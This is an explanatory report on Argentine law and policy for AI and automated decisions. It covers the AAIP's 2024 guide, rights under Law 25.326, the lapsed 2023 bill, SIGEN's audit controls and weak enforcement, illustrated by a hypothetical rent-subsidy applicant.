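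Under another provision of the decree, a breach of good faith by anyone involved counts as an abuse of rights under the Civil and Commercial Code. UNESCO and the UN human rights office (UNESCO and ACNUDH, 2024) object that this departs from international standards because it could lead to sanctions against the person requesting information. They cite an inter-American model law under which nobody may be punished for making a request. They also criticise the decree for allowing a narrow interpretation of public information. Under the decree, officials are to report repeated requests, or a clear departure from good faith, to the AAIP. This is a practical worry for someone investigating an algorithm, since one answer about training data tends to lead to several more requests.

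Three members of Congress asked a federal court to strike down the decree. In *Frade, Monica Edith y otros c/ EN* (2024), the Juzgado Contencioso Administrativo Federal 3 dismissed their claim on 21 October 2024 because none of them had shown a personal injury. The judge said that a challenger must have had a request refused under the decree, and added that the ruling did not endorse the decree. A researcher would have such a case if an agency refused to release a bias test because it was a "working paper". Wider criticism has continued, and in June 2026 *El Gobierno suma retrocesos en materia de transparencia y control externo* (Celichini, 2026), a report in the newspaper La Nación, counted changes to public information access among the government's setbacks for transparency and outside control.

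### Rights over automated decisions

Ana has a more direct route through Law 25.326, whose chapters on data protection principles and individual rights apply throughout the country. The law defines personal data as information of any kind about an identifiable person. On a plain reading, that includes her score, so she can request it along with her other data. If she finds the van in that data, she can demand a correction.

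Article 20 offers an older and stronger protection than the explanation the AAIP discusses, but only against the state. A court ruling or administrative act that assesses human conduct may not rest solely on computerised processing that defines a person's profile or personality. An act that breaks this rule is void and cannot be corrected later. The AAIP leaves article 20 out of the guide's discussion of automated decisions, which is surprising in a guide for public bodies.

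The city's rejection of Ana is an administrative act, so the dispute would be about article 20's other conditions. A program that only compared her declared income with the limit would hardly define her profile. A model that infers hidden income from her jobs and possessions comes closer, and the city would have to argue that it was assessing her finances, not her conduct. The city would also point to the officer's signature, but article 20 concerns the basis of the decision, and if the officer saw only the score, the score was the only basis. Ana would have a reasonable argument, but her success would be far from certain. A bank's customer could not use article 20 at all, because a bank's decision is not an administrative act.

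The right to an explanation covers both. It comes from criteria that the AAIP approved in January 2019. It applies when a controller uses automated processing to make a decision that significantly harms someone, and that person may ask for the logic behind the decision. This wording suggests that a general description of the model is not enough, and that the city should explain what raised Ana's score. The AAIP does not specify what an adequate explanation contains. One useful explanation would be that her score would have been 55 without the van.

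AAIP's *Resolución 4/2019* (2019) makes the criteria compulsory for everyone subject to Law 25.326, even though their title refers to guidance and best practices. It cites the agency's power to issue rules. The recitals link the explanation to the right of access, since article 15 of the law requires a controller to give people clear information in accessible language. The AAIP's reading therefore has firm support in the statute, although a court could still decide that the article requires only an explanation of the terms in a file.

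The resolution also limits the right in a way that the AAIP's summary in the guide omits. Its recitals refer to decisions based "únicamente" (solely) on automated processing, and Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* describes the right in the same way. The guide's version seems to include any harmful decision that relies on automated processing. An organisation could cite the narrower wording and say that a member of staff took the final decision, as the city would with its batches of signatures. The resolution should prevail because only it is binding. Neither document gives the person a right to a new decision. According to Baker McKenzie, the AAIP had taken no enforcement action over AI or automated decisions as of December 2024, so no published penalty had yet addressed the limit.

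Convention 108+, the modernised Council of Europe treaty, would add a right to be heard. The AAIP's guide lists a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, along with rights to human intervention, to express a view and to dispute the decision. Baker McKenzie's summary describes narrower rights to learn the reasoning behind the processing and to object to a harmful automated decision that ignores the person's views. Under either version, the city would have to let Ana explain that she sold the van.

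People cannot rely on the treaty yet. Argentina ratified it on 17 April 2023, and the AAIP wrote in the guide that it was close to taking effect. But in its resolution of 20 November 2026 on transfers abroad, the AAIP recorded that the treaty was still not in force.

The 2023 bill, which Congress has not passed, contains the most detailed protection. It would let people refuse decisions based wholly or partly on automated processing if those decisions have harmful legal effects, other negative effects or discriminatory effects. It defines a partly automated decision as one without significant human intervention, so an officer's signature on a batch of unread files would no longer protect the city. People could demand human review, give their point of view and contest the result. The bill would also forbid automated processing that discriminates, particularly on the basis of sensitive data.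 These rules would bind companies as well as the state.

On request, the controller would have to give clear and complete information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision, while respecting commercial and industrial secrets. If secrecy prevented an answer, the authority could audit the system for discrimination, errors and bias. This is a sensible compromise for a supplier with a valuable model, but it leaves the applicant dependent on the authority, which "puede" (may) carry out an audit but has no duty to. Even a thorough audit of the model might miss a single outdated entry in a vehicle register, so Ana would still need access to her own records.

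## How does the guide fit with Argentina's other AI policy?

Since 2019 Argentina's governments have issued plans, programmes and guides on AI, but few binding rules. Different offices wrote these documents under three presidents. The AAIP's guide builds directly on only one of them, a June 2023 set of recommendations for public bodies.

### Policy before the guide

The Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología produced the country's first AI plan, the *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), at the end of Mauricio Macri's presidency. According to the AAIP, officials prepared it in 2018 and 2019 through consultations and working groups with outside institutions. Its proposals start with talent (education and skilled staff). Macri left office in December 2019, and the next government started over with its own programme.

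An office of the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs created that programme through Resolution 90/2021, issued on 30 November 2021. It supported the Economic and Social Council, an advisory body, in developing AI skills. Marval's *The National Office of Knowledge Management Created the Artificial Intelligence Program* lists the programme's functions, which include encouraging research, signing training agreements and helping AI products move from laboratories into use. None of them concerns the risks of AI to the people it affects. In 2022 the council created a national multidisciplinary AI centre, and Argentina joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international group that grew out of the OECD's work.

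In the same year, the Fundación Sadosky, a public-private technology foundation, published a guide to data science for public bodies. That guide already had sections on transparency and data protection, so the AAIP was not the first to raise these subjects with Argentine officials.

The government addressed AI ethics more formally in 2023. On 1 June the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información's *Disposición 2/2023* (2023) approved the Secretaría de Innovación Pública's *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia Artificial Fiable* (2023), a manual for public sector staff who lead, build or buy AI projects. The disposition's four short articles approve the manual and a diagram of project stages, set the date of entry into force and order publication. The secretariat later called the disposition the national public sector's first regulatory act on AI, which is generous because it creates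 no penalty and does not order any public body to follow the manual.

Three months later, the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' *Decisión Administrativa 750/2023* (2023) created an interministerial round table on AI to design a strategy for the whole executive. Its recitals mention new risks to individuals and society and the need for regulation to reduce them. The members were the chief of cabinet's office, seven ministries and the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs. The AAIP was not a member, even though it enforces the data protection law and had published its own AI programme four days earlier. The coordinators could invite other public bodies, but the AAIP had no guaranteed seat.

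### What the AAIP added to the 2023 recommendations

The AAIP presents its guide as a deeper treatment of two subjects in the 2023 manual, transparency and personal data. It keeps the manual's four stages and reuses its account of where bias comes from. The two texts differ more in their audience and level of legal detail:

| Subject | 2023 recommendations | AAIP's 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Public sector | Public and private organisations, academics and civil society |
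| Formal approval | Disposition 2/2023 | None |
| Before building | Decide whether the problem needs AI at all; imagine that the project has failed and ask why | Study feasibility and carry out a data protection impact assessment |
| Data | Classify by confidentiality; check sources and quality | Find a lawful basis, register databases, minimise data, set retention periods |
| Testing | Let future users try a prototype in realistic conditions | Test performance, security and bias; keep separate datasets |
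| Human alternative to an AI service | Organisations must provide one | Organisations should consider providing one |
| After an ethical incident | Act immediately and keep the case for study | Report it to the competent authority |

The guide's main addition is its detail on Law 25.326. It also extends to companies, which matters because banks, insurers and employers make many of the automated decisions that people care about.

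Some useful advice became weaker or disappeared. The Secretaría de Innovación Pública wrote that a human alternative "se deberá establecer" (must be established) wherever a service uses AI. The AAIP kept much of the sentence but changed the verb to "se sugiere" (it is suggested). The agency may have softened the wording because it was now also addressing private companies, on which it cannot impose such a duty. But it could have kept the stronger wording for public bodies.

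The manual also recommends that teams consider whether AI is necessary before they start a project. The AAIP asks for a feasibility study, which addresses that question less directly. A city can show that a fraud model is feasible without considering whether a simple check of income records would be enough. Public bodies would do better to use the two texts together than to treat the newer one as a replacement.

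### The international sources

The ethical framework comes from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The 2023 manual adopts the Recommendation's ten principles, including proportionality, human oversight, privacy and explainability. The AAIP focuses on the principles closest to its own powers. It also refers readers to UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, which covers more than the data protection method the agency developed with Uruguay.

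The AAIP took most of the guide's technical description from the OECD, including the life cycle, a definition of an AI system, the diagrams of how a system works and much of the list of risks. Argentina is not an OECD member but has signed up to its 2019 AI principles, which, like the guide, are not binding.

The AAIP borrowed four levels of risk from the EU's AI Act, ranging from unacceptable to minimal. Credit scoring is in the high-risk group, while chatbots are in the limited-risk group, whose duties mainly concern transparency. The level determines what a supplier must do in Europe but has no legal effect in Argentina, so a bank there that labels its scoring model "high risk" gains no new duties. The AAIP also misdates the European law, saying it was approved on 21 April 2021 and took legal force on 13 March 2024. Those are the dates when the European Commission proposed the law and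 the European Parliament voted for it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Latin American sources had more influence on the transparency advice. The AAIP describes a Chilean study that led to a public repository of government algorithms, and Colombian research that produced a database of 113 automated decision systems in public bodies. The repository and database let outsiders see which systems exist. In its transparency sheet, the AAIP asks each organisation to publish its own information, but the guide does not propose a national register to collect it.

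### The national government's approach since December 2023

Javier Milei became president in December 2023 with a programme of deregulation. His government has treated AI mainly as a way to attract investment and make the state more efficient. Law 27.742 of July 2024 created an incentive regime that offers 30 years of stable tax, customs and currency rules to investment projects of at least 200 million dollars in several sectors, including technology. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre project in Argentina worth up to 25 billion dollars. Investors in such projects must still comply with Law 25.326.

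The government kept the round table but changed its leadership. In September 2024, the same month the guide appeared, the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' *Decisión Administrativa 899/2024* (2024) made the Secretariat of Innovation, Science and Technology its chair. The new members included the ministries of justice and of deregulation, but again not the AAIP. The decision's recitals focus on modernising the public sector, with transparency and accountability among the expected benefits, whereas the 2023 recitals had also discussed AI's dangers. The government did not change the original article on the round table's purpose, so the round table's official task is still to design a strategy within an ethical framework.

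The Security Ministry's Resolution 710/2024, issued in July 2024, went further than any of these documents in putting AI to use. It created a unit to use AI to prevent and investigate crime, whereas the guide only gives advice. The unit's tasks include monitoring open social networks and websites, using facial recognition on live security camera images, and analysing past crimes to predict future ones.

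The AAIP dated the guide June 2024, before the unit existed, and did not mention the unit when it published the guide in September. The guide still describes several of the dangers. It warns that facial recognition makes more errors with women, especially those with darker skin, and that AI creates more opportunities for surveillance without consent. Its list of unacceptable risks under European law includes criminal assessments based only on personality profiles.

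Police forces can rely on article 23 of Law 25.326 where their missions strictly require it, so these warnings do not make the unit's work unlawful. A programme that searches camera images for one wanted person is easier to justify under that test than one that collects the posts of everyone at a protest. An impact assessment would help the ministry show which uses it considers strictly necessary.

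The AAIP differs in tone from the rest of the executive because it was finishing work already under way before the change of president, and the new government did not stop it. Beatriz Anchorena, who headed the agency when it issued the guide, had taken up the post in 2022 under the previous government. The agency's programme and many of the guide's sources also date from that period.

### Newer guidance for public bodies

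In June 2026 the Sindicatura General de la Nación (SIGEN), the national executive's internal auditor, issued a 16-page guide to controls on AI. It covers the federal public sector and complements SIGEN's general internal control standards, according to Marval's *SIGEN Sets Controls for the Use of AI in the Public Sector*. SIGEN's guide does not cover private companies or provincial governments.

SIGEN distinguishes between two situations. In one, an employee uses a general tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini that has no connection to the institution's systems. The employing body must have a policy on such use, approved by its IT department, and controls to keep staff from exposing non-public information. Its lawyers must examine the tool's terms. When the tool helps with an important decision, a person must review the result, and staff must record that AI produced or assisted with the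 content. Canal-AR, a technology news site, reported these details in *La SIGEN publicó una guía para controlar el uso de inteligencia artificial*.

This fills a gap in the AAIP's guide, which organises its advice around the life cycle of a system. That suits an organisation that is building or buying a system, but offers much less to a manager whose staff paste pension files into a chatbot on their own initiative. Law 25.326 still applies to those files, including its duties of secrecy and security.

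SIGEN's other set of controls covers AI systems that are part of an institution's own processes. It has fourteen objectives, from planning and feasibility to launch, traceability and incident management. One objective covers attacks that use malicious data to make a model fail. Every member of the development team must sign an ethical commitment, which closely resembles the document in the AAIP's guide. The AAIP also wants the organisation to publish its document.

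SIGEN is stricter about human supervision. As Canal-AR explains, the people who operate a system must be able to understand and explain its results, and staff need training not to accept those results automatically. Responsibility stays with officials. A national agency that signed rejections in batches, as in the rent subsidy example, would have trouble meeting this standard.

Both guides draw on OECD and UNESCO principles, but SIGEN has a more practical way of getting public bodies to comply. Its auditors can compare a ministry's records with a list of controls and report what is missing. SIGEN cannot fine the ministry, and its guide gives individuals no new right to challenge decisions. Even so, a public manager is likely to worry more about an unfavourable audit than about failing to follow a preliminary guide.

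Buenos Aires province approved its own framework for AI in public administration in July 2026. La Nación's *La provincia de Buenos Aires aprobó un marco para regular el uso* (2026) describes the framework as treating AI as a tool for improving public management and widening people's access to rights. The AAIP is also concerned with the people who use public services, but it starts from AI's risks rather than its benefits. A framework for the provincial administration cannot set rules for private companies or national agencies, or lower the protection that Law 25.326 gives to residents' data. A provincial benefits office therefore has to follow both the framework and the law, and the AAIP's guide can help it comply with the law.

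### The 2023 bill and its rivals

The AAIP designed much of its guide around a 2023 bill that it expected Congress to pass. The bill would have made demonstrated responsibility a legal principle and added a right to move one's data to another organisation, along with the rights over automated decisions. The executive sent it to Congress in June that year, six months before the change of government. Under Law 13.640, a bill generally lapses if neither chamber passes it by the end of the following parliamentary year. Neither did, so the bill expired in early 2025. The guide still refers readers to it as the likely future of Argentine law.

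There are now several proposals to replace the 2000 data protection law. Juan Manuel García writes in *Protección de datos* (September 2026), a column for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, that some bills in Congress would raise the level of protection, while one from the executive would be a "retroceso" (step back). He describes the debate as stuck. Paraguay, by contrast, adopted its first general data protection law in November 2025, and Chile was preparing to apply a reform.

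García argues for strong data protection law on the grounds that most AI systems depend on personal data. A program that analyses customers' complaints, a sales database combined with consumer profiles and an algorithm that helps to choose job applicants all process such data. A data protection law can therefore restrict AI without mentioning it. For the same reason, Congress would loosen the rules for AI if it narrowed the definition of personal data or widened the exceptions to consent.

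Derechos Digitales campaigns for stronger privacy rights, so it is not a neutral judge of the executive's bill. Lighter duties would suit the government's deregulation programme and might appeal to technology investors. But a much weaker law would put at risk an arrangement that lets European companies send personal data to Argentina without special contracts. The arrangement depends on the European Commission recognising Argentina's data protection as adequate, which it has done since 2003 and confirmed in January 2024.

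For users of the guide, the most important provisions in any new law would be those on impact assessments, data protection officers and automated decisions, because these are the areas where the AAIP's advice goes furthest beyond Law 25.326. A law that included such provisions would make much of the guide's voluntary advice binding. The 2026 bill on data transfers within the state is narrower, since it would only amend the existing law.

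Members of Congress have also introduced bills on AI itself since 2023, several of them modelled on the EU's risk levels. Congress has yet to pass a general AI law, so companies' duties still come from data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination law.

### Use and enforcement

There is little public evidence that organisations follow the guide, though a company might use its checklist internally without telling anyone. The transparency sheet is meant to be published, so if many public bodies had adopted it, completed sheets should be easy to find. However, there is no national register, so a researcher has to search one website at a time.

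The earlier recommendations also had a modest reach. The Secretaría de Innovación Pública began a course on AI in 2022 and had trained 184 people from 13 provinces by August 2023, a small number for a country with 24 provincial-level governments. The secretariat planned further workshops with UNESCO for people designing AI projects.

The AAIP has also done little to enforce the law on AI. As of December 2024, Baker McKenzie knew of no action by the agency over AI or automated decisions. In August 2023 the agency had begun investigating Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. That case concerned the collection of biometric data more than decisions by an AI system, but it showed that the agency could act on a new technology under the old law.

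Some of this weakness is outside the AAIP's control, since only Congress can raise the fines in Law 25.326 or add duties missing from the law. The agency also has to handle many other complaints, most of them unrelated to AI.

But the AAIP could do more with the powers it has. Article 29 of Law 25.326 lets it require public and private bodies to hand over documents, programs and other material about the processing of personal data. It could use this power to ask ten banks how they explain automated loan refusals, since its 2019 criteria already require an explanation. It could then publish the answers without naming customers or revealing trade secrets. This would need no new law, and companies would probably learn more from it than from another guide. The agency's November 2026 resolution on data transfers shows that it is still willing to use its powers.

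The courts have so far provided the stronger check. In September 2022 a Buenos Aires city judge ruled that the city's use of live facial recognition to find fugitives was unconstitutional, because the city had introduced the system without the safeguards required by law. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2023. The case began with a lawsuit by a civil society group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, not with a sanction from the AAIP.
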